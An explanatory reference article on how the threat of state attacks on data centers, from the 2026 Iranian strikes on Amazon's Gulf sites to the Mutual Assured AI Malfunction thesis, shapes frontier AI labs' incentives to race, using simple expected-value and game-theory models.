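# How the threat of state attack changes the race incentives of frontier AI companies

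## What AI companies race for, and how a state could attack them

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They compete on speed, and they all depend on data centers to train and run their models. In 2026 data centers became regular military targets. Iran hit Amazon's in the Gulf in March, and by the fall Russia and Ukraine were striking each other's. Some theorists expect that governments will also attack rivals' AI projects to stop them before they succeed. How much either danger should matter to a private developer depends on what it gains from going fast and on who pays for the damage.

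### What a lab gains by being ahead

A company's race incentive is the private gain it expects from developing faster than its rivals, minus the costs and risks it bears itself. Harm to outsiders affects this incentive only if a court or regulator makes the company pay for it.

Anthropic described its side of the race in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. An S-1 sets out an American company's finances and risks for investors. Lawyers draft the risk pages broadly, partly to ward off lawsuits, so an entry there is weak evidence of how likely the company thinks an event is, and the business figures are more informative.

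AI companies race first for customers. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion from April to June, more than twice the previous quarter's revenue, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic招股书自曝五大风险* (2026). Revenue grew by 45 percent the next quarter, to $16.8 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) treats this as a slowdown and links it to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals' in practical use. If he is right, having weaker models for even a few months slows a company's revenue growth almost immediately. Anthropic's computing bills don't shrink when its growth slows. As Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, the company has committed to years of payments for computing, while its customers can leave whenever they like.

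Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic has raised $141 billion, by Mowshowitz's count, and people investing on that scale are paying for future growth. Competition for researchers probably adds to it too, since they have reason to go where the best models and the most chips are, though the evidence for this is thinner. Russia, by contrast, is weak in AI because it lacks advanced chips and lost engineers after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to Connor Martin's *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026).

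The largest prize, and the hardest to value, is being first to use AI to build better AI. Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop" in this way as Anthropic's core business plan, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. If the loop works, a small lead could compound, and being first would be worth far more than this year's sales. Any interruption would therefore be damaging. 凤凰网 reported that Anthropic told investors even a brief shortage of computing power could make it fall behind quickly.

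Much of the risk from racing falls on people who have no stake in the companies. Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It also conceded that its models might develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place (Associated Press, *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI*, 2026). Shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but everyone else would bear the rest of such a loss without having shared in the profits.

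Anthropic's legal form softens this a little, because it is a public benefit corporation and Delaware law requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects. But one company's restraint does not slow its competitors. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company even if no other company does, but wants its other proposals for controlling the pace of frontier development to bind the whole industry. It has a commercial reason for that position. As Zhou (2026) noted in *The China Clause*, Anthropic warned that tighter rules in Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places scale faster.

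Unlike with these other harms, at least part of the damage from a state attack would fall on the developer itself.

### Who owns the buildings

How large a part depends on ownership. Labs rent much of their computing from cloud providers, the companies that own data centers and sell time on the machines inside, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Oracle. 凤凰网 drew Anthropic's main commitments from the filing:

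| Supplier | Commitment | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161 billion | five-year lease |
| SpaceX | $121 billion | Anthropic can cancel with 90 days' notice |
| Google | $114 billion | through 2033 |
| Amazon | $110 billion | through 2036 |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | through 2033 |

These add up to about $551 billion. Mowshowitz puts the company's total commitments higher, at roughly $800 billion.

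Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two clusters of data centers, under an agreement recorded in SpaceX's prospectus and described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A missile that hit one of them would destroy SpaceX's property and interrupt Anthropic's work. Google reportedly supplies Anthropic with up to a million chips of its own design, drawing more than a gigawatt of power, and also owns Google DeepMind, one of Anthropic's main competitors. A strike on a hall full of those chips would destroy Google's property and deprive Anthropic of their use.

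This split weakens the incentive to protect the site. The owner chooses the location and how heavily to fortify it, but would directly lose only the building, the equipment and the rent. The tenant could lose its place in the race, yet has to bargain for protection that the owner would build. Iran's strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers divided the losses in a similar way. AWS committed to replacing its damaged equipment, while customers who had kept their data only at the worst-hit sites could not get it back.

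Renting computing capacity also has an advantage, because a company can spread its work among several providers. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* credits Anthropic with doing this deliberately. The analyst also warns that contracted capacity does not necessarily have power, permits and a working connection. Only capacity that has all three would help after a strike.

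### Easy to hit, slow to replace

In an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin argues that data centers are vulnerable because they are large, they are fixed in place and their systems are integrated.

Data centers have historically averaged about 100,000 square feet, a little under two American football fields. Campuses for frontier AI can be far larger. The original plan for Stargate UAE, a campus that Iran has threatened by name, covered ten square miles. Most data centers also stand above ground, where an enemy has plenty of time to find them. An owner can't move a data center the way the United States flew its B-1 bombers out of Britain in October 2026, and few places suit a new one equally well.

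Integration matters because servers are useless without the equipment around them. Security Magazine likens a large campus to a self-contained city, with its own cooling, fuel stores, backup power and utility connections spread over a wide area. Writers for the Modern War Institute, a research center at the US military academy at West Point, add that a campus can have dedicated power plants and transmission lines and use up to five million gallons of water a day. An attacker therefore has many ways to stop the servers without hitting them. Damage also spreads from one system to the next. In the Gulf, the drones damaged the buildings and disrupted the power supply, and then the fire suppression system poured water over equipment that the explosions had not damaged.

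Data centers are slow to replace because they take so much money and labor to build. In September, six months after the strikes, AWS concluded that it could not restore what it had hosted exclusively at two of its Gulf facilities. Chips can delay rebuilding even more than the buildings do. Ukraine's strikes on the Russian internet company Yandex hit data centers that held three supercomputers built on American Nvidia processors, which Russia cannot easily buy again. An American lab could order new chips but would have to wait behind other buyers.

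Owners have spent little on physical protection so far. A report for the Security Industry Association (Dunton 2025) put this spending at 5 percent or less of the construction budget at many sites, and sometimes under 1 percent for the largest companies, which often cut it late in the design. The association represents firms that sell such protection, so it benefits if the figure looks low. Doubling the security budget would also do little against a missile if the money went to fences and cameras.

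NBC News conservatively estimated 27 attacks on data centers in 2026 as of October 17. The Conflict and Environment Observatory's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) cites this estimate and adds that more attacks followed. Reports of individual strikes make the total plausible. According to InternetUA's *Хмарні мішені* (2026), Russian attacks damaged or destroyed about ten data centers in Kyiv in September and hit some of them twice. The first strike damaged the premises of one company, Cosmonova, and the next knocked out its data center. Attacks also hit three Amazon sites in the Gulf, three Yandex sites, and one that Russia's Sberbank was still building. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* records a March 11 strike on a data center in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah. Together, these reports cover about eighteen sites, before counting repeat strikes.

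Most of them served banks, websites, phone networks and ordinary cloud customers. Yandex develops AI, but one Russian university estimates that Russia trails the United States and China by as much as three to five years.

### Four kinds of attack

*Theft* of a model means copying its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that a thief with the weights can reproduce the model for far less than it would cost to train one. The victim still has a working model but loses much of the advantage of having built it first.

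*Sabotage* is covert damage to a project, through a cyberattack, an insider or tampered equipment. In April 2024 hackers linked to Ukraine's security service took down the Russian data center OwenCloud and destroyed 300 terabytes of data, according to a Kyiv Independent report cited by War on the Rocks. Arson is a cruder method. In October 2026 somebody tried to set fire to a data center in Vilnius. Lithuanian officials blamed Russia, though CEOBS thinks the arsonists were probably after Starlink satellite equipment.

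A *wartime strike* is an attack on a data center as part of a war fought for other reasons. The attacker may target the site because it supplies the enemy's army or because its loss would make life harder for the enemy's population. A *preventive attack* has the narrower aim of keeping a rival from gaining a decisive advantage through AI. The term refers to the attack's purpose rather than its method, so it covers both missile strikes and covert sabotage by a government.

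For a company deciding how fast to go, the difference between a wartime strike and a preventive attack matters most. The risk of a wartime strike depends mainly on where a site is and whom it serves. Russia justified one attack on a Ukrainian data center by claiming that military intelligence used it, as Morales (2026) reported in *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations' institute for disarmament research (UNIDIR), explains why such claims are hard to rule out: armed forces now rely on commercial clouds, and the same data centers handle military and civilian work. The risk of a preventive attack depends on how far ahead the developer is, so nobody has a reason to launch one against a lab in third place.

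Some invented figures show why this changes the incentive. Suppose that pulling further ahead is worth $10 billion to a lab, and that losing its main site would cost it $20 billion. A 2 percent chance of a wartime strike is an expected loss of $400 million whether the lab leads or trails, so it is a good reason to build in another country but no reason to slow down. If the extra lead instead raises the chance of a preventive attack from 1 percent to 30 percent, it adds $5.8 billion to the lab's expected losses, which cancels more than half of the $10 billion gain.

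The two risks overlap. A lab with the best models is an attractive supplier to its country's armed forces, and supplying them can make its data centers military targets in a war that has nothing to do with AI. In *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, the military historian Phillips O'Brien (2026) expects attacks on data centers even in conflicts short of war, as governments learn how much depends on them.

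The strikes described above all belong to wars with other causes, and Ukraine had no Russian lead in AI to fear when it bombed Yandex. The case for expecting preventive attacks therefore rests on theory. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models two rival states, each of which can raise its own computing power or degrade the other's by targeting its chips, electricity, water, data or skilled workers. Once an arms race starts, each side has a motive to hold the other back as well as to build. But the model is a diagram of causes and effects with no estimated quantities, and it assumes that AI becomes an instrument of national power. It shows why a state might attack, but not how likely an attack is or how large a lead would provoke one.

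## The Mutual Assured AI Malfunction thesis, seen from a company's side

The best-known forecast of preventive attacks on AI projects is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who co-founded the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect that a state with sole control of it could dominate all the others, and that its rivals, foreseeing this, would sabotage the project first. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

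Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is less like mutual assured destruction than its name suggests. Mutual assured destruction relies on a state retaliating after it suffers a nuclear strike. Under MAIM, a state attacks first, once a rival's project looks like an imminent threat, as *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains in response to critics. A lab could therefore become a target without having harmed anyone.

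### From spying to missiles

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to start with espionage to learn what a lab is building. They think this is easy at most AI companies. The next step is covert sabotage, in which an insider tampers with the training data or the model's weights, or hackers quietly degrade the training run. The finished model then disappoints, and the lab may not know why. If that isn't enough, a state can launch an open cyberattack, for example on a data center's cooling or a nearby power plant. Physical strikes on data centers come after that, though Hendrycks and colleagues thought in 2025 that these would probably be unnecessary. The final escalation is to threaten things unrelated to AI.

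The lower steps on MAIM's escalation ladder mainly hurt the lab. Spoiling a training run wastes the lab's money and sets it back months, but the cloud provider's building stays intact and the provider may still collect its rent. A missile would hurt both companies. A lab that takes MAIM seriously should therefore worry about hackers and insiders well before it worries about missiles, and its cloud provider has less reason to share that worry.

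The clearest red line in the thesis is an intelligence recursion, in which AI does AI research and development with full autonomy instead of helping human researchers. A lab can improve its products and win customers without approaching this line. Crossing it promises the biggest lead over rivals, but is also the step most likely to provoke an attack.

It may also be hard to tell how much progress would provoke an attack. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis expects AI to speed up researchers' work gradually. If so, no single advance would clearly justify an attack, and a lab could not be sure how close it was to provoking one.

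### What the thesis asks of companies

MAIM is a theory about states, but private companies run the leading American projects. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer light-touch law to nationalization and want the projects to stay private. Under their proposal, developers would leave large data centers unfortified and put them in remote places, so that an attack would kill few civilians. States would inspect one another's sites. Labs would need enough security to keep their models from terrorists and other rogue actors, but not enough to keep out a superpower.

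"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that AI data centers should stay exposed to attack because mutual vulnerability keeps the peace. A rival state that sees a lab building an impregnable data center may strike before it is finished. The paper also considers fortification impractical. It estimates that an underground data center could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that total spending could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Insiders and hackers could still compromise the site.

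This is a lot to ask of a company, because its owners would have to leave very expensive property open to attack for the sake of international stability. Hendrycks and colleagues don't discuss who would compensate the owners after an attack, or whether anyone would insure them. Building in a remote place protects the neighbors more than the servers, and it may even make a strike easier to order because fewer people would die.

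"Superintelligence Strategy" doesn't discuss data centers in third countries. An American lab that builds in the Gulf gives its rivals a target outside the United States and exposes itself to the host country's enemies.

A threat between governments can change a company's behavior in two ways. The government can restrain its labs to avoid an attack, or the labs can factor the danger into their own decisions. Abecassis doubts that governments will restrain their labs. He argues that they may let private firms keep pursuing superintelligence for fear that intervening would spoil their chance of winning. If he is right, the threat's effect on a company depends largely on how the company itself weighs the danger.

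### A simple model of one lab

The following model is this reference's own illustration, and its figures are invented.

Private value = (1 − h)V − h(1 − s)L − C

Here h is the chance of an attack and V is the project's value to the lab without one. An attack destroys V and causes a further loss L, such as ruined equipment and broken contracts. The state or an insurer covers a share s of L, but nobody can restore the lab's lead. C is the cost of protection, initially set to zero.

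Suppose that, if not attacked, a fast project is worth 100 and a slow one 80, and that L is 60 for both. The chance of attack is 20 percent for the fast project and 5 percent for the slow one. Without cover, the fast project has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 60 = 68, and the slow one 0.95 × 80 − 0.05 × 60 = 73. Changing one assumption at a time gives the other two rows.

| Assumption | Fast | Slow | Better for the lab |
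|---|---|---|---|
| No cover, and slowing lowers the risk | 68 | 73 | Slow |
| State or insurer covers 80 percent of L | 77.6 | 75.4 | Fast |
| No cover, and the risk is 20 percent at either pace | 68 | 52 | Fast |

In the first row, the lab slows down for purely selfish reasons, giving up a fifth of the project's value to remove three quarters of the risk. But the lab would do better by going fast if that carried a risk of 16 percent instead of 20, or if slowing down reduced the project's value by 30 instead of 20. Nobody can estimate the chance of a preventive attack to within four percentage points, so a real lab can't use the model to decide what to do. The model does show that fear of attack can slow a company only if the danger is large and slowing down removes most of it.

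In the second row, public or private cover reverses the lab's choice, because the lab keeps the gains from speed and passes on most of the damage. With these figures, the lab switches to going fast when cover reaches about 56 percent of the loss. Renting buildings and chips from a cloud provider can have the same effect without any government program. If the provider, as owner, bears two thirds of L, the lab's own loss falls to 20, and going fast is slightly better for the lab, at 76 against 75.

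Cover encourages speed only if it is underpriced. If an insurer charged each lab its expected payout, the fast lab would pay 9.6 and the slow lab 2.4. Subtracting those premiums brings the fast lab's value back to 68 and the slow lab's to 73, so slowing down is again the better choice. A free government guarantee, by contrast, is worth four times as much to the fast lab as to the slow one.

It is difficult to set the right premium for an attack that has never happened, but there is a precedent. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

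Governments can also try to make attacks less likely. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes that the United States commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state steals model weights or attacks AI infrastructure. If this halved the risk at both speeds, the fast project would be worth 84 and the slow one 76.5, even without any cover. Good deterrence prevents damage, which compensation doesn't, but like compensation it can make racing more attractive.

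A lab could also buy protection for itself. If hardening cut the fast lab's risk from 20 percent to 10 percent, the lab should be willing to pay up to 16 for it. With 80 percent of the loss covered, the lab would pay only up to 11.2, so a government or insurer that offers cover has good reason to require protection in return. The actual cost of protection is a separate question, especially at Security Level 5 (SL5), a standard meant to withstand the most capable state attackers.

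The third row fits a wartime strike, where the risk is the same at either pace. The expected loss is then the same too, so slowing down can't benefit the lab, whatever the figures. Moving to a safer site does help. A fast project at a site with a 5 percent risk is worth 92, so the lab should be willing to pay up to 24 to move.

### When several labs share the risk

So far the lab has controlled its own risk by choosing its pace. It would have much less control if a rival state reacted to the leading American project, whichever company ran it. If one lab slows down and another keeps going, the rival state still sees the United States pulling ahead. The slower lab loses customers and remains about as likely to be attacked, at least if the attacker targets the whole American industry. With the figures above, slowing down while competitors keep going is worthwhile only if it cuts the lab's own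 risk from 20 percent to below about 9 percent.

An example with two labs shows the problem. Suppose both face a 20 percent risk if either goes fast and a 5 percent risk if both slow down, and a lab that goes fast alone gains some of the other's customers, which raises the value of its project from 100 to 120. One lab's results are then:

| | Other lab goes fast | Other lab slows down |
|---|---|---|
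| This lab goes fast | 68 | 84 |
| This lab slows down | 52 | 73 |

The two labs face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by going fast, whatever the other does, so both go fast and each earns 68. If both had slowed down, each would have earned 73.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use the same structure to set out, and then reject, the case for states racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent humans across all cognitive tasks. They accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think it is implausible that an opponent is certain to race and that each side can influence what the other does.

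How hard it is for labs to escape the race depends on how much one gains by going fast while the other slows down. If going fast alone made the project worth 105 instead of 120, it would yield 72, less than the 73 from slowing down together. Each lab would then want to slow down if it trusted the other to do so. If the project were worth more than about 106 to a lab going fast alone, trust wouldn't be enough, and the labs would need an enforceable agreement.

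*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result for a different danger, a global catastrophe caused by the race to AGI itself. In its account of a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only when the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance that the strike succeeds, D is the destruction if it fails and I is a fixed cost of acting. The prize therefore has to be larger when a nuclear war would be more destructive. In the AGI race, waiting doesn't make the catastrophe less likely, so D doesn't affect a player's decision. Likewise, L doesn't affect the decision of a lab that can't lower its risk of attack by slowing down.

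Lab leaders describe the pace of AI as a collective problem. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities and warned that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reported that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, responded favorably, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. A company in front has a commercial reason to favor a joint slowdown, which would help preserve its lead. These statements also aren't evidence that labs fear foreign attack, since the dangers Amodei opens with are loss of control, misuse and economic disruption.

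An attack on a single lab would create a different incentive, because its competitors might gain its customers and researchers. Suppose that only the leader faces the 20 percent risk, and that a successful attack on it would be worth 30 to the second lab. This raises the second lab's expected value by 6, from 73 to 79. The second lab then has a reason to stay just behind the leader and little reason to help defend it.

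Competitors can't count on gaining from an attack on a rival. They may depend on the same cloud provider, so an attack on Google's data centers could hurt both Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They may also have to compete for replacement chips. The attacker has little to gain from hitting one lab if another American company is only a few months behind. It would have to hit several to hold back the whole country, and those companies would then share the risk again. An attack on one lab makes most sense when that lab is far ahead of everyone else.

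### Would the threat change what a company does?

A lab can lower its risk of attack by slowing down only if the rival state notices. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that states can follow each other's progress well enough. Spies can count chips and data centers, but AI also advances through better algorithms, which are harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that cost far less to develop than comparable American models. Spies would also have to watch many labs, some with several sites. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions whether great powers would recognize the threshold of superintelligence before a rival crossed it.

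Some of the resulting mistakes would harm companies that pose no threat. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares to sabotage a bid for superintelligence, when China is only planning a national cloud service. Similarly, a lab that slowed its research but kept buying chips to serve its customers might look as dangerous as before, and so give up its lead without lowering its risk of attack.

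Hendrycks and Khoja reply that security at most labs is lax enough for well-resourced states to get the information they need. They add that, by most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to notice it. They also argue that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. In the longer run they want states to verify each other's projects, and they expect the threat of sabotage to push governments to accept this. Abecassis finds the argument circular, since a state can't credibly threaten to punish activity it needs inspections to detect.

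For a company, the bigger problem with this reply is that it relies on bad security. A foreign agency that can check a lab's progress can probably also steal its work, and Arnold warns that little separates the two. A lab that keeps spies out protects its trade secrets but makes its intentions harder to judge.

Labs can also spread their training over several sites. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a developer can rebuild a destroyed data center or move its training elsewhere, and that decentralized training would make each site less important. Abecassis adds that different organizations operate the hardware and that the machines differ, so a single cyberattack is unlikely to reach them all. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of its potential targets. In the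 tabletop exercises he describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged and slowed each other's AI projects but never stopped them.

Defenders of MAIM answer that frontier development still needs huge concentrations of chips. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the data centers are too large and produce too much heat to build underground easily, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting against all of this would take money and time that a lab needs to stay competitive. One defender, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, accepts that training may eventually need less centralized computing. States could then agree to keep it centralized anyway, or threaten any project that tries to build a large data center underground. A company that dispersed its chips only to avoid outages might then appear to be preparing for something worse.

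Delay matters more to a company than to its government. Abecassis sees a weakness in MAIM because sabotage would probably only slow a project down, and a state that hopes to dominate the world will tolerate delays. A lab's customers are less patient, and a few months with weaker models seem to have been enough to slow Anthropic's growth. Half a year of sabotage could let a domestic competitor overtake a lab while the country's AI industry carried on. A threat too weak to deter a government might therefore still deter a company, as long as the attacker didn't delay the company's competitors just as much.

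All of this assumes that companies believe the threat. Wildeford and Delaney give good reasons to doubt it. Under a policy from 2018, the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and China would run an even greater risk if it fired a missile at an American data center. Governments also regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data center as unacceptable. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) share many of these doubts, though they think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

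Hendrycks and Khoja respond that norms will change once governments understand what superintelligence could do. They add that the lower steps of the ladder, spying on a rival's technology and preparing to disrupt it, are already the job of intelligence agencies and cyber commands, which need little persuading. MAIM also doesn't require anyone to identify the attacker, since a lab can fear sabotage that nobody will ever trace. This is a fair answer for covert sabotage, but it does much less to make the threat of missile strikes believable.

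The defender of the thesis who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's essay concedes that a state could protect its projects by threatening all-out retaliation, which the commenter calls "effective hardening" and considers plausible but destabilizing. A lab would probably welcome this protection, since the government would bear the burden and the lab would not have to slow down.

Such protection is weaker abroad. The United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, where Iran hit Amazon's data centers, have no nuclear weapons of their own. In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, Soliman (2026) considers the strikes a deliberate attempt to create hesitation about the Emirates' plans for AI infrastructure. Iran was already at war with the United States and Israel, so it did not have to start a war to carry out the strikes.

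## Iran's strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers

Iran struck Amazon's Gulf data centers during a war, in retaliation against the United States and Israel. The customers known to have suffered were mostly banks, payment companies and delivery apps, not frontier labs. But frontier labs also rent from AWS, and the strikes tested how well a cloud provider's backup systems, contracts and insurance hold up in wartime.

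### From March to September

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. Iran responded by launching drones and missiles at nearby states, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain.

Published accounts differ on when Iran struck Amazon's data centers. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, puts all three strikes on the morning of March 1, with the two in the UAE before sunrise. But according to an AWS notice relayed in Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), the trouble in the UAE began at 4:51 a.m. Pacific time, which is 4:51 p.m. in the UAE. The earlier timing may come from mistaking Pacific time for local time. Elastic's *Connectivity disruption for AWS Bahrain (me-south-1)* (2026), a log kept by a software company that uses AWS, first mentions power problems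 in Bahrain at 9:23 a.m. local time on March 2. So the drones probably reached the UAE on the afternoon of March 1 and Bahrain by the next morning.

AWS at first reported a "localized power issue", then confirmed on March 2 that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged one in Bahrain. Sentivel's outage tracker, *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, reproduces these notices. Iran may not have been aiming at the Bahrain facility. Just Security's legal analysis, *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, notes that the drone could have narrowly missed it or been on its way to something else.

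On March 24, w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) relayed a Reuters report of a second disruption to AWS in Bahrain amid drone activity, though AWS posted no notice of a new incident. On April 1, an Iranian strike hit the headquarters of Batelco, a telecommunications company that hosts AWS systems, according to Business Today's *Iran strike damages Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* (2026). Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed an Iranian attack and a fire at a company's facility but did not name the company (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*). The same day, the database company MongoDB told its customers that their systems in Bahrain were not operational. AWS later wrote that damage to a second part of its Bahrain network in April had taken its service offline across the country. The Batelco strike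 is the most likely cause of that damage.

Goldman (2026), in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, dates the first attack on the Bahrain data center to April 30, but that appears to be a mix-up. MongoDB's running log of the outage, *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), shows that AWS announced on April 30 that recovery would take several months.

A ceasefire followed, but President Trump declared it over in July. On July 21 the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which had carried out the earlier strikes, announced that it had destroyed Amazon's "central data infrastructure" in Bahrain with cruise missiles. *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026) reports that CNBC could not verify this. Goldman describes satellite images of extensive damage to the AWS facility, though some of it may date from the spring. AWS's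 Bahrain service had been down since April, so the July attack probably interrupted very little, but it may have destroyed equipment from which AWS still hoped to recover data.

On September 15, AWS gave up on restoring anything that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026). Most customers had moved elsewhere by then. AWS is replacing its damaged equipment in the UAE and still working on recovery in the other two zones. For Bahrain, it has promised only a further update in early 2027.

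### Amazon's military customers

Iran justified the strikes by pointing to Amazon's work for the American military. After the March attacks, Fars, a news agency with ties to the IRGC, wrote that Iran had struck the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in enemy military and intelligence activities (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The Intercept (2026) takes this to mean that Iran wanted to highlight the sites' role, which seems more plausible than a literal reading, since bombing a data center is an unlikely way to find out what it does.

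Iran gave two reasons for the July attack. In a Telegram post, it called Amazon a cloud provider for American military intelligence, according to Goldman. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026), quoted the IRGC as calling the attack a response to American strikes on the construction site of the Darkhovin nuclear power plant. The reasons are compatible, since the Darkhovin strikes could explain the timing and Amazon's contracts could explain the choice of target.

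Amazon works for the US military. It shares the Pentagon's $9 billion Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle. AWS also hosts the Maven Smart System, military software made by Palantir, according to RUSI. Several news organizations reported that American forces used Anthropic's model Claude, running on AWS, to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles during the strikes on Iran.

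None of this shows that the Gulf data centers did military work, since a job on AWS can run elsewhere, such as in Virginia. The United States requires cloud contractors to keep military data inside the country unless it is on a military base or an official approves an exception. Just Security's lawyers know of no such exception for the Gulf. An Air Force contractor quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* said that classified government work stays in facilities reserved for the United States, but thought that some contractor and non-operational data may have been at the damaged sites.

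Militaries prefer to run AI close to the fighting because distance adds delay. Just Security therefore considers it more likely that a military would use a Gulf data center to run AI than to store files. But this is speculation, and no public evidence supports it.

RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran could tell whether the United States or Israel used the particular data centers it hit. RUSI suggests that Iran had other reasons to attack, such as frightening investors away from the Gulf and hurting the technology companies that drive the American stock market. If so, AWS could not have protected its Gulf sites by keeping military work out of them.

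### The target lists

On March 11 Tasnim, another Iranian news agency with ties to the IRGC, listed about 30 locations across the Middle East, including offices and data centers, as "enemy technology infrastructure". They belonged to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, IBM and Palantir, among others, and several were in Dubai and Tel Aviv (Desmarais, 2026).

On March 31 the IRGC threatened 18 companies, accusing American technology and AI companies of helping to design and track assassinations. It said it would hit one company's facility for every further assassination in Iran. It told employees to leave their workplaces and people living within a kilometer to evacuate, and set a deadline of 8 p.m. Tehran time on April 1. Most of the 18 were technology companies, such as Nvidia, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Palantir, but the list also included JP Morgan, Tesla and Boeing (IntelliNews,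 *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations*, 2026).

Amazon was on Tasnim's list but not on the IRGC's, yet the Batelco strike damaged its systems. *Iran Hits Bahrain Site Hosting Amazon Web Services In First Strike* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported the strike more than six hours before the deadline. A company could not have relied on the IRGC's list to know whether it was safe, or for how long.

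The companies Iran named are better evidence of its aims. Their nationality and ties to the American government explain the list much better than their progress in AI does. The list includes a bank, a carmaker and an aircraft manufacturer, which a state trying to stop a rival's AI project would have little reason to threaten. It also includes Google and Meta, which develop their own models, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, even though American forces were reportedly using Anthropic's model against Iran. Iran did separately threaten Stargate UAE, the campus in Abu Dhabi where OpenAI is a partner.

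Two of the 18 companies on the list are from the UAE, according to w.media's *Iran threatens US tech companies, Trump says war objectives "nearing completion"* (2026). One of them, the AI company G42, had to phase out equipment from China's Huawei before Washington would let it buy American chips. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that G42 was listed because it sided with the US. That is plausible, and it means that siding with the US to get the best chips can also make a company a target for America's enemies. The article's argument that the Gulf's data centers had become part of the American war effort is less convincing, because its evidence is that Claude runs on AWS, which doesn't show what the data centers in the Gulf were used for.

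### When a data center is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict sometimes allows an enemy to attack a dual-use site, which serves civilian and military customers at once. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined the 1977 treaty that sets out the main rules, but the same rules bind them as customary law.

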